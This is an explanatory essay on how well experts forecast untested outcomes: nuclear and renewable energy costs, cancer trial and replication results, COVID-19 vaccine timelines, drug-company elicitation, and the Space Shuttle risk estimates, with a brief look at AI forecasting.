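The expert estimates in that comparison came from *Expert Assessments of the Cost of Light Water Small Modular Reactors* (Abdulla, Azevedo and Morgan, 2013), a study of both large and small reactors based on interviews with sixteen experts. The interviewers told the experts to assume a "favorable" regulatory environment, which may partly explain the low estimates. The experts' middle estimates ranged from $4,000 to $16,300 per kilowatt of capacity for a 45-megawatt reactor and from $3,200 to $7,100 for a 225-megawatt reactor. These are "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the plant could be built in one night.

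The closest real project to the smaller design was a planned plant in Idaho with six reactors from NuScale, whose original reactor design produced 45 megawatts. By 2023 each reactor was to produce 77 megawatts, and the plant's estimated cost had risen from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, or about $20,100 per kilowatt. The utilities cancelled the project that November. After adjustment for inflation, the experts' estimates range from about $5,200 to $21,000 per kilowatt, so the plant's last estimated cost was close to the most pessimistic expert's figure.

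For the larger design, the best comparison is a project in Ontario. In 2025 the provincial government approved four 300-megawatt reactors of the type that received a US construction permit in 2026. The budget was 20.9 billion Canadian dollars, or roughly US$12,500 per kilowatt. The experts' estimates for the 225-megawatt reactor ranged from about $4,500 to $10,000 per kilowatt in 2025 dollars, so even the highest was below the Ontario budget. The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because project budgets usually include interest and other items that overnight costs leave out. But the final cost could exceed the budget, as nuclear budgets have often risen during construction.

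Some of this risk is visible before construction starts. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, RAND Corporation, 1981) covers 44 plants, mostly in the chemical, oil and minerals industries. Many of them used a technology that no one had used commercially before. For each cost estimate, the study divides the estimated cost by the actual cost, so a ratio of 0.5 means that the plant cost twice as much as estimated.

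A few features explained most of the variation in this ratio. Estimates were further below the actual cost when more of the plant was unproven technology, the plant had more linked processing steps, impurities were likely to cause trouble, and engineers had done less work on the site and the design. Estimates that left out items such as land or start-up costs were also worse. In the RAND equation, each additional 10 percentage points of unproven technology lowers the ratio by about 0.03. For example, a plant built from familiar equipment with a ratio of 0.80 costs 25% more than estimated. If half of the same plant were unproven, the ratio would be about 0.65 and the overrun about 54%.

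Merrow, Phillips and Myers also found that, once open, plants with more new steps fell further short of their planned output, as did plants that processed solids rather than only liquids and gases. The equations may fit these 44 plants better than they would fit new ones. But they use information available at the time of the estimate, so an investor can use them to correct a forecast.

### Are experts too gloomy about small units and too hopeful about large plants?

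Factories make solar panels by the million and can find savings with each new production line. Builders of large plants have few such chances, and each site has its own problems. The results so far suggest that experts may underestimate both effects, and so be too pessimistic about the cost of small mass-produced units and too optimistic about the cost of first-of-a-kind large plants.

Several studies support parts of this explanation. Gambhir and colleagues cite research showing that technologies with smaller units have higher learning rates, and that simpler or more standardised ones improve faster. Meng and colleagues' statistical models gave lower 2030 costs than the experts did for more modular technologies, and higher costs for less modular ones. This pattern fits the explanation, but nobody knows the 2030 costs yet, so it shows only that the experts and models disagree.

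Offshore wind fits this explanation less well. Experts were far too pessimistic about its cost, even though a typical offshore wind farm in 2019 had a capacity of 500 to 700 megawatts, as much as a fairly large power station, and its turbines were growing. One could defend the explanation by pointing out that a wind farm consists of many identical turbines, but then the explanation would depend on repetition rather than size.

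Size alone does not explain reactor costs. Designers hope to build small reactors in factories, but no factory has yet made a long series of them, and the first few still have most of the problems of a pioneer plant despite their small output. Novelty does not fully explain the costs of large reactors either, because those costs rose even after decades of experience. Gambhir and colleagues attribute the rise partly to a lack of standard designs and to greater scale and complexity. They also cite research describing a declining industry that was losing companies and skills.

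A better version of the explanation is that experts underestimate how much costs fall when companies build the same thing repeatedly for a growing market, and how much they rise when that does not happen. This fits solar, onshore and offshore wind, and nuclear power, but those are only a few cases, and we already know how they turned out. The explanation would also be hard to use for forecasting, because market growth depends on subsidies and auctions that an engineer may be unable to predict. Expert errors also do not always continue in the same direction. According to Way and colleagues, the cost of most technologies has stayed roughly constant after adjusting for inflation, and carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. Halving every expert estimate, as the experience with solar power might suggest, would have worked badly for these technologies.

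### When there is no cost history

A technology that nobody has built often has no trend to extrapolate. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the research institute CMCC's account of the comparison by Meng and colleagues, says expert-based methods are often the only source of information about emerging technologies. Wiser and colleagues defend elicitation even for wind, arguing that it was no less accurate than the alternatives in 2015 and that few other methods estimate probabilities. The second argument is weaker now that learning curves also come with tested error ranges.

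Those ranges need data, however, and Way and colleagues had only a short and erratic record for electrolysers. Their electrolyser forecasts were less accurate than their forecasts for solar or wind. *The structure of technological learning* found that forecasts for electrolysers can differ substantially even with the same learning rate. Even with a formula, forecasters in such cases have to use expert judgment to decide, for example, whether experience in one country or with one type of machine lowers costs for the others.

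The world has built very few floating wind farms, which are used in water too deep for fixed foundations, and experts disagree widely about their future costs and reliability. Angliviel de La Beaumelle, Tehranchi and colleagues (2025), in *Floating offshore wind on the U.S. West Coast*, contacted 63 experts and obtained 19 sets of answers about costs and failures 10 and 20 years ahead. Cost estimates differed by a factor of at least three. For most parts of the system, estimates of the chance that a component would fail badly in its first five years ranged from 0.01% to 20%. Some of this disagreement was about what counts as a bad failure, since experts who gave very high probabilities explained that they had minor, quickly repaired failures in mind.

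Such small panels can also produce misleading averages. The middle estimate for an alternating-current offshore substation rises from $195 million 10 years from now to $240 million 20 years from now because one expert with low estimates answered only the 10-year question. Only three experts estimated the cost of anchors and moorings, and people at development companies were reluctant to share what they knew. The interviews are still useful for showing which parts are most uncertain and why, but the middle figures are not reliable enough to budget from.

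Another approach is to ask experts about a technology's design, which they can judge better than its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. Experts rate how complex each component is and how much builders must adapt it to each site. Analysts then look up how fast costs fell for past technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power (which uses mirrors to collect heat), the resulting cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83% to 100%. However, the experts gave their ratings after the costs were known, so hindsight may have influenced them. A harder test would be to rate technologies such as floating wind now and check the forecasts against actual costs once companies have built enough of them.

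## How well do medical experts predict whether an untested treatment will work?

Expert judgment is easier to test in medicine than in energy. Before a clinical trial starts, the investigators usually enter it in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov. They name its primary outcome, the measurement used to judge whether the treatment worked, and state how many patients they plan to recruit and when they expect to finish. Researchers can then ask experts for probabilities and score those forecasts when the trial ends, with little room to argue about what they meant. Researchers also have thousands of trials to choose from.

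Such judgments matter because cancer research has too few patients and resources to test every promising treatment, an ethicist who studies them told The ASCO Post. Most drugs that enter trials fail. *Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2*, a 2020 review, reports that 30% of drugs and vaccines fail in phase I, which mainly tests safety. Of the remainder, 69% fail in phase II, which looks for signs of benefit, and 42% of those left fail in phase III, the large final trials. Of the products that pass all three phases, 15% are never approved. Multiplying the pass rates (0.70 × 0.31 × 0.58 × 0.85) gives 0.107, so roughly one in ten products that enter trials is approved.

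That is the base rate for a drug entering its first human trial. The base rate for a single trial achieving its primary outcome is much higher, often 40% to 50%.

### Cancer specialists and other people's trials

Much of the evidence comes from a group led by Jonathan Kimmelman, who studies research ethics at McGill University. The group asked 137 oncologists to estimate the probability that each of five ongoing randomised trials in their own specialty (lung, colorectal or genitourinary cancer) would achieve its primary outcome. Their average forecast was 34%, and 40% of the trials succeeded, so they estimated the overall success rate fairly well.

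The medical experts had almost no ability to predict which untested treatments would work. Their average Brier score was 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%, and much worse than the 0.19 of an algorithm trained on base rates. Picking probabilities at random would have scored 0.33.

A separate measure, the AUC, shows how well forecasters tell successes from failures. It is the chance that they give a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score about 0.5 and perfect forecasts would score 1. The individual oncologists scored 0.52. Averaging their forecasts improved the Brier score to 0.25 by removing the extreme answers, but it added no knowledge of which treatments worked, and the AUC of the averages was only 0.43.

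These results depend on only about fifteen outcomes, from five trials in each of three specialties. A later study by the same group was more favourable to experts. *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (Doussau, Kane and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,217 forecasts on 25 trials, made by 148 specialists in breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma. Half of the specialists first practised on five recently completed trials and saw how accurate they had been. The practice made no significant difference. Brier scores were 0.21 with practice and 0.22 without, and AUCs were 0.73 and 0.70.

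Both groups did significantly better than someone who always answers 50%. This alone is weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster who knew only that 30% of trials succeed would also score 0.21. The AUCs are better evidence, since anyone who gives every trial the same probability gets exactly 0.5. The later study probably deserves more weight than the first, because it had more trials and the team registered its plan in advance. Still, 25 outcomes are few, and the two studies' results may differ partly because they covered different types of cancer.

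### Investigators and their own trials

*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of the principal investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials on many diseases, of whom 740 replied. Each investigator forecast whether their trial would find a statistically significant benefit, recruit all its planned patients and close by the registered date. For comparison, the researchers calculated how accurate the forecasts would have been if every trial had been given the base rate from other trials, which was 48% for a positive result, 54% for full recruitment and 27% for closing on time.

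| Forecast | Trials scored | Average forecast | How often it happened | Investigators' Brier score | Base-rate Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Closing on time | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

The investigators did know something about their treatments, since their AUC for positive results was 0.76. Their Brier score was poor mainly because they were too optimistic. If all of them had given probabilities 16 points lower, their score would have fallen from 0.25 to about 0.22. A funder could apply a correction like this to future forecasts, provided that investigators did not learn about it and raise their answers. Lowering the closing-date forecasts would improve their score far more, because investigators were much more over-optimistic about dates. But investigators who felt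 sure of finishing on time did so hardly more often than the others (the AUC was only 0.55), so even the corrected forecasts would do little to help a funder identify which trials would finish on time.

About 22% of the investigators gave their trial at least a 90% chance of a positive result, which is hard to justify even on their own assumptions. Researchers often plan a trial to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the benefit if the treatment works as well as they hope. Since it may work less well than that, such a trial's overall chance of success should normally be below 80%.

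The survey took at most five minutes and didn't reward accuracy. Only one in six investigators replied, and some may have wanted to sound confident about their own projects. The scoring was strict, since a trial that recruited 99 of 100 planned patients counted as a failure. Even so, the gap between 72% and 13% for closing dates is too large to blame on trials that finished a few days late.

Personal involvement may not explain all of the optimism. Benjamin and colleagues mention an earlier study of neurology trials in which the trials' own investigators were no more hopeful about the treatment than independent experts were. On the other hand, the 137 oncologists, who were judging trials they mostly did not run, had no general tendency to expect success.

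### Cancer researchers and laboratory findings

Before a drug reaches patients, scientists test it on cells and animals. Experts in the field should be well placed to predict whether another laboratory would get the same result. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 cancer researchers and 58 trainees to do this for the first six mouse studies in the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, a large effort to repeat published experiments.

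On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a repeated experiment would again find a statistically significant effect, and a 50% chance that the effect would be as large as in the original. Results were available for five of the six studies at the time of the analysis, and none found a significant effect or one as large as the original. The researchers' Brier score was 0.55 for predicting significance, 0.26 for predicting the size of the effect, and 0.40 overall.

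Forecasters could have done much better by giving each replication an 11% chance of success, which would have scored 0.01. Scientists at the drug company Amgen had already reported that they could not reproduce 89% of the cancer findings they checked.

Greater knowledge of the topic did not help. Experts scored 0.61 for predicting significance on studies close to their own work and 0.52 on the others, although this difference could be due to chance. More confident experts were also less accurate. Experts did somewhat better than trainees at predicting significance, and more-cited researchers did better than less-cited ones.

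All five replications failed, so the most pessimistic forecaster was bound to score best, and the study cannot show whether anyone could tell good findings from bad ones. Critics have also questioned whether the replications were faithful to the original experiments, and two were judged uninterpretable. The forecasters may therefore have been right about some of the biology but wrong about how hard it is to repeat an experiment. Misjudging either would be expensive for a company deciding whether to build on a published finding.

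Results from other fields are mixed. Benjamin and colleagues cite a study in which economists forecast whether findings would replicate. Their forecasts were related to the results and did better than a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. In a similar study of psychologists, the forecasts were not significantly related to the results, and the market did better.

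### Are trials unpredictable by design?

Ethics committees are supposed to approve a randomised trial only if the expert community does not already know which treatment is better, a condition called clinical equipoise. Doctors do not run trials of treatments that obviously work, and companies drop those that look hopeless. The results of the remaining trials are hard to predict, so one could argue that poor forecasts show only that the committees are applying this condition properly. *Predicting Harms and Benefits in Translational Trials*, a 2011 article, cites analyses of randomised cancer trials in which new treatments proved better than existing ones about as often as they proved worse. It interprets this to mean that the judgments behind such trials are fairly reliable in the aggregate.

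This explains an AUC near 0.5 well. If every trial were a coin toss given everything known beforehand, expertise could not improve it. But it does not explain a Brier score of 0.29, because an expert who recognised the uncertainty would answer 50% and score 0.25. With coin tosses, a forecaster who says p can expect a score of 0.25 + (p − 0.5)². A forecast of 30% or 70% therefore adds 0.04 to the expected score, which is the difference between the oncologists' score and the score from always answering 50%. Equipoise requires only that the community as a whole be uncertain, so individual experts can still be confident. However, confident experts who disagree about a coin toss cannot all be well calibrated.

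The objection also does not apply to forecasts of recruitment and closing dates, which were the investigators' worst. No ethics committee requires uncertainty about whether a trial will find enough patients, and trials that find too few expose people to risk for little benefit. The objection does not apply to the replication project either, because it chose its experiments through a standard search of the literature, not because experts were unsure about them.

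The objection does show that trial forecasts test experts only on the hard cases. They don't measure how well experts reject bad treatments earlier, because nobody runs trials of the rejected ones. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare laboratory research to a diagnostic machine used to decide which ideas should go forward to patients. They conclude that many findings it currently puts forward do not replicate, but that nobody has properly measured how well it performs. A high failure rate could even be sensible if missing a good drug is much worse than testing a bad one.

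### When would a COVID-19 vaccine arrive?

In the summer of 2020, experts were instead too pessimistic about how soon a COVID-19 vaccine would be ready. For *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2020) asked 28 vaccine specialists between 23 June and 5 July when a vaccine would reach three milestones in the United States or Canada. Half of the specialists had at least 25 years of experience. Each gave a best guess and the soonest and latest dates they considered likely. The table compares their typical answers, as reported in McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion*, with what happened.

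| Milestone | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results from a trial of at least 5,000 people | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | By December 2020 |
| Vaccine for those at highest risk | February 2021 | March or April 2021 | December 2021 | US health workers from mid-December 2020 |
| Vaccine for the general public | June 2021 | September or October 2021 | July 2022 | Late spring 2021 |

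All three milestones came at about the typical "soonest" date or before it. The experts had not attached probabilities to these dates, so nobody can calculate their coverage, but the errors were all in the same direction. The experts also gave a 40% chance that the first large trial would find no benefit, and a 30% chance that the first widely used vaccine would need a warning about serious side effects. Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2022), in *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*, surveyed about 2,000 members of the public around the same time, whose median dates were within three months of the experts'. US officials and news reports that spoke of early 2021 were closer to the actual dates.

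Forecasters underestimated how quickly Covid-19 vaccines could be developed. Earlier vaccines had taken 15 years or more, but their makers had usually run the stages of development one after another and waited for funding between them. In 2020 governments paid for the stages to overlap. According to *Pandemic preparedness and response*, regulators approved the first vaccines within 326 days of the sequencing of the virus's genome. Saloni Dattani, writing in UnHerd (2020), suggested that forecasters had started from peacetime schedules and listened to experts who were trying to keep expectations low.

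Forecasters may also have given too little weight to the number of attempts. By mid-July 2020, at least 22 candidates were in human trials. If each had only the usual 10% chance of approval and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed was 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. The outcomes were not really independent, since many candidates targeted the same part of the virus, and the calculation does not estimate when a vaccine would be approved. Still, the base rate for one vaccine is a poor guide to whether the world will get any vaccine.

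Crowds and people with strong forecasting records did no better at first. In May 2020, superforecasters at the company Good Judgment gave a 9% chance that a vaccine would be widely available before April 2021, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *‘Superforecasters’ Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (2020). UnHerd reports that superforecasters' estimate for large-scale distribution by April 2021 rose from 5% in May to 70% in September and 98% in December. In July, the prediction market Hypermind put the chance of US approval that year at just under one in three, according to Kahn's *Will we have a COVID-19 vaccine this year?* (2020). Kahn contrasted this with the wealth manager Pictet, which had told clients that a vaccine by the end of the year was 80% likely, and suggested that the investors were wrong. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's median date for vaccinating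 ten million people was September 2021, but this happened on 30 January that year (*When will a vaccine targeted at the 2019 novel coronavirus (Covid-19)*).

The most direct comparison of experts with practised forecasters comes from McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu, in *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*. They recruited ten experts in vaccines and related fields and eleven people from the top 1% of forecasters on Metaculus, and averaged their forecasts with equal weight. In June 2020 the group's median date for the first approval of a COVID-19 vaccine in the United States or the European Union was May 2021, and in July it was April 2021. They later asked specifically about emergency authorisation in the United States, and the median date was February 2021 in the August survey and January 2021 in the September survey. The vaccine was authorised in December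 2020. The later forecasts were fairly accurate, but by then the large trials were under way.

The wording of the question greatly affected the answers. In September the same group expected approval through the normal process about nine months later than emergency authorisation. Some of the error in other surveys may therefore have been about which legal route regulators would use rather than the science. But the group also misjudged the science, because in August it expected a vaccine with emergency authorisation to be about 50% effective, and the first one was 95% effective.

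The published version of the study, *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing* (McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu, 2022), found no significant difference in accuracy between the experts, the practised forecasters and their pooled forecasts. Pooling did protect against the worst individual answers.

A more elaborate method was also too pessimistic. In October 2020, *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues, 2020) combined expert interviews with a mathematical model of all the candidates and estimated a 50% chance of a vaccine good enough for a strict regulator by the end of April 2021. The results changed greatly with more optimistic or pessimistic inputs, so the model could not correct for experts who were too gloomy.

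All these forecasts concern one extraordinary project, so together they count as little more than one error. The error is similar to those made about solar and wind power, where experts underestimated how much governments and markets could speed up progress.

### How drug companies turn judgment into a probability

Drug companies have to decide whether to pay for a large trial before knowing the result. In 2014, GSK introduced formal elicitation of expert judgments to help with this decision, and it used the method more than 60 times in the following years. Dallow, Best and Montague describe the programme in *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017). The company uses data from earlier studies where it can, and turns to experts when the data are missing or do not quite fit, for example because the earlier patients had a milder form of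 the disease.

GSK's procedure follows the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF). The experts first review a summary of the evidence. Each then privately estimates the size of the drug's true effect, giving a range and the probabilities of values within it. A facilitator shows the group all the estimates, and the experts discuss why the estimates differ. Finally, they agree on one probability distribution, meant to describe what a reasonable outsider would believe after hearing the discussion.

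Statisticians combine this distribution with the trial's design by calculating the chance of a positive result for each possible effect size, then averaging those chances, weighted by how likely the panel thinks each size is. Suppose the panel gives a 40% chance that a drug works as well as hoped, a 30% chance that it works half as well and a 30% chance that it does nothing. A trial with 90% power to detect the hoped-for effect has about a 37% chance of detecting an effect half that size, and a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit if the drug does nothing. The probability of success is therefore 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.37 + 0.3 × 0.025, or about 48%. A manager who relied only on the 90% figure would be far too confident, as were the investigators who were almost sure of a positive result.

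A drug often needs good results on more than one measure, so the panel may also have to judge how the measures are related. If a drug has a 60% chance of succeeding on each of two measures, its chance of succeeding on both is 36% if the results are independent and 60% if it always succeeds or fails on both. One way to assess this relationship is to ask the experts how likely it is that the two results will both be above or both be below their middle estimates.

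Much less is known about whether the resulting probabilities are accurate. GSK does not appear to have published a comparison of its panels' forecasts with later results. Sixty forecasts would be enough for a rough check. If their average probability was 60%, about 36 of the projects should succeed, and fewer than 28 successes would be hard to explain by chance. But a company tends to cancel projects that its panel thinks are unlikely to succeed, so most of the forecasts it could check would be optimistic ones.

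In one encouraging case, experts at a SHELF workshop judged an asthma drug's prospects before the final trials were complete, and their judgments agreed well with the results. But this is a single example, and people who develop a method have more reason to publish a case in which it worked than one in which it failed.

For rare diseases, there may be too few patients for data to show whether a treatment works. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for researchers planning trials in these diseases, says nobody can guarantee that experts' beliefs are accurate. It advises researchers to check those beliefs against the trial data and to decide in advance what to do if the two conflict. It also notes that draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration recommends eliciting experts' judgments in certain settings, so these judgments could soon affect approvals as well as investments.

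### Can AI models do better?

The natural test would give experts, crowds and AI models the same set of trials to forecast before any results are known. Nobody seems to have published such a test yet, though recent work covers parts of it. *AUTOCT* (2025) presents a system in which language models research past trials and suggest features that might predict success, and a conventional statistical model then learns from those features. On a benchmark of past trials, the system performed about as well as models that specialists had tuned by hand, but the paper did not compare it with doctors' forecasts.

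Benchmarks of finished trials also carry a risk that the language models learned the results during training. *AUTOCT* limited its system's searches to two databases, partly to keep out information that was not available when each trial began, but this does not remove anything the models had already learned.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compared AI models with people on questions from two quarters of a Metaculus tournament. The best models had better Brier scores than the general crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts. The experts had strong forecasting records but were not specialists in the subjects, and the questions were general. The models are also more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence of how today's models would compare with oncologists.

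## How well did engineers estimate the failure risk of spacecraft and reactors before they had run?

Forecasts of serious accidents are much harder to score than forecasts of clinical trial results. Spacecraft and reactors rarely fail, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand can look correct for years.

### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to calculate a system's failure probability from the estimated failure probabilities of its parts, because they can't, for example, launch a new spacecraft a thousand times to see how often it fails. They choose an accident, such as a reactor losing its cooling, and list the chains of events that could lead to it. They then estimate the probability of each step, multiply the probabilities along each chain and add up the results.

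Suppose a reactor's cooling pumps run on electricity from the grid, and the grid connection fails once every ten years. The reactor has two diesel generators, either of which can power the pumps alone, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 of attempts, or one in 10,000. The pumps would then lose all power once in 100,000 years.

The result changes if one in ten of each generator's failures has a cause that also stops the other, such as a flood, dirty fuel or the same maintenance mistake made on both. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Shared causes would then stop both generators in 0.1 × 0.01 of attempts, or one in 1,000, while separate failures would coincide in only 0.009 × 0.009, or about one in 12,000. The pumps would lose power once in about 9,000 years, eleven times as often as in the first calculation. A third generator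 would hardly help if the same causes stopped it as well. Engineers who assumed that all three failed independently would expect one loss of power in 10 million years, but the true figure would be about one in 10,000 years.

The result therefore depends mostly on the shared fraction, which is hard to measure. Even a thousand test starts of one generator, for example, don't show how often a flood would disable several at once. For a new design, engineers often have to rely on judgment, which led the European Space Agency to support early research on weighting experts by their accuracy.

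Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) explain in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that risk assessments work well for failures that spread through connections the designers intended, but usually miss accidents in which parts affect each other in ways nobody planned. Both Space Shuttle disasters were accidents of this second kind. In one, hot gas from a leaking booster rocket struck the fuel tank next to it, and in the other, foam from the tank broke the edge of a wing.

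### What NASA believed about the Shuttle

One NASA risk estimate for the Apollo programme was far too pessimistic. It put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent", according to Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers would do "irreparable harm" and stopped the analysis. Six of the seven attempts to land on the Moon then succeeded. If each attempt had a 5% chance, the probability of that result would be about one in ten million. Fear of failure may have helped to prove the estimate wrong by making the engineers more careful. But NASA concluded that careful design mattered and statistics did not, and it carried this view into the Shuttle programme.

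The Shuttle first flew in 1981. In January 1986, on the 25th flight, Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, describes estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew that ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates of risk, and management gave the lowest. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

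Past launches did not support the lower figure. Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Many of these failures occurred on early flights of new designs, so Feynman considered 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature rockets. With special care, engineers might get the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle used two solid-fuel boosters, so even a failure rate of 1 in 100 per booster would mean a booster failure in about one flight in 50.

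NASA had already seen figures like these. The Shuttle was due to launch Galileo, a space probe carrying plutonium, and NASA had to have the risk assessed because an accident could scatter the plutonium. According to Jones, the first study identified the boosters as the greatest danger and found that they had failed about 1 time in 40. NASA set this record aside and "decided to assume" a rate of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The Air Force objected that the new figures had "no quantitative justification at all". NASA's Johnson Space Center then did its own analysis and estimated the probability of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

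NASA officials argued that the record of uncrewed rockets did not apply, because for a crewed vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. He suggested that managers either wanted to reassure the government, which paid for the programme, or sincerely believed their figure because they hardly talked to their own engineers.

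The engineers also disagreed with each other. For the Shuttle's three main engines, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, while those at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Feynman made a rough estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half of that period. If just one more surprise occurred in the next 250,000 seconds, the risk would be about 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

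Neither of the Shuttle's two losses came from the main engines. This fits Rocketdyne's estimate, but the programme's 135 flights are too few to rule out Marshall's. If the engine risk were 1 in 300 per flight, as Marshall estimated, there would still be a 64% chance of flying all 135 without such a loss.

### How much can a run of safe flights show?

Before the Challenger accident, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If the chance of a loss is p on each flight and the flights are independent, the chance of n safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For 24 flights it is 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 12%, so the record was compatible with a loss rate as high as one in every eight or nine flights.

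The rule of three divides 3 by the number of trials without a failure to give an approximate upper limit on the failure risk, at 95% confidence. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to show, at that confidence level, that the risk was no higher than 1 in 100,000.

| What happened | Chance if the risk is 1 in 100,000 | Chance if the risk is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No loss in the first 24 flights | 99.98% | 79% |
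| At least one loss in 25 flights | 0.025% | 22% |
| At least two losses in 135 flights | About 0.0001% | 39% |

The 24 safe flights therefore provided almost no evidence for one estimate over the other, whereas a single loss was nearly 900 times as likely under the engineers' figure. Even before the accident, the chance that the argument for 1 in 100,000 contained a mistake was much higher than 1 in 100,000.

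NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of about 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' figure. But with so few losses, the 95% confidence interval for the average risk is wide, from about 0.2% to 5%.

The early flights provided another kind of evidence. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the segments of a booster, as Create Digital describes, and on several flights hot gas had leaked past rings or eroded them. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. Since a ring in a test had failed only when cut a full radius deep, officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. A new bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, because the design has already failed.

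Officials also had a formula for predicting erosion, but some rings had eroded twice as deeply as it predicted. Counting each of these flights as a success discarded the most useful information they had produced. The second ring offered little independent protection in January 1986 because the same cold weather affected both rings.

### How dangerous were the first flights?

Near the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA estimated the risk of its early flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, applied the latest risk model, which included the lessons of 30 years of flying, to the Shuttle as it had been at earlier dates, and estimated a risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, relays slightly different figures from the newspaper Florida Today: 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for each of the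 next sixteen and 1 in 90 by 2011.

If these figures are right, even the engineers who said 1 in 100 were too optimistic by a factor of about ten. Flight software alone carried a risk of 1 in 600 on the first flight, according to Orr (2015), which is more than 150 times management's figure for the whole vehicle. Feynman had praised the testing of this software as "of the highest quality".

The retrospective figures are also estimates, and hindsight may have made them too high. They imply that NASA should have expected two or three losses in the first 25 flights, but it had one. If the figures are right, the chance of one loss or none was about 25%, so the record is consistent with them.

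Benjamin and colleagues used the same model to estimate how accurate a careful assessment could have been at the time. They replaced the probabilities for the two kinds of accident that later happened with much lower ones, as if nobody yet knew about the danger. This reduced the estimated risk just before Challenger to about a fifth of the full estimate. Poor communication and wishful thinking therefore explain much of management's error, but honest analysts would probably have underestimated the risk too.

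Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights and fell mainly after the accidents, when engineers knew what to fix. NASA put the risk at 1 in 50 when flights resumed in 1988 and had lowered its estimate to 1 in 254 by 1998, according to The New York Times (2005). That estimate was at its lowest when the risk began to rise. In December 1998, NASA began flying tanks with foam applied without Freon. More debris then struck the Shuttle, and in the retrospective model this raised the total risk by about 80%.

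### Flight rate and cost

The Shuttle's planners made equally poor forecasts of how often it would fly. According to *Criticism of the Space Shuttle program*, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, said in 2007 that it was designed to be cost-effective at one flight a week, "a goal that was never credible". It flew 135 times in 30 years, or between four and five times a year. The accidents explain little of the shortfall, because the Shuttle had averaged only about five flights a year even before the Challenger accident.

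The same article gives an early forecast of $260 per kilogram carried to orbit, or roughly $1,200 after adjusting for inflation. The final average was about $60,000, some fifty times as much. That average includes the Shuttle's development costs, which the forecast may have left out, but these alone cannot explain so large a gap.

Jones (2019), in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*, calls the Shuttle an extreme example of advocates exaggerating what a project will do and understating its cost and schedule. The Shuttle also had engineering problems. Its designers wanted the main engines to last 55 missions, but Feynman reported that technicians had been replacing one type of fuel pump every three or four missions.

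When engineers could not work fast enough to meet the original safety criteria, NASA officials gradually relaxed them so that flights could leave on time. An outsider in 1985 could not have measured the risk of an accident, but could easily have seen that NASA was flying far less often than it had promised.

### The Reactor Safety Study and the accidents that followed

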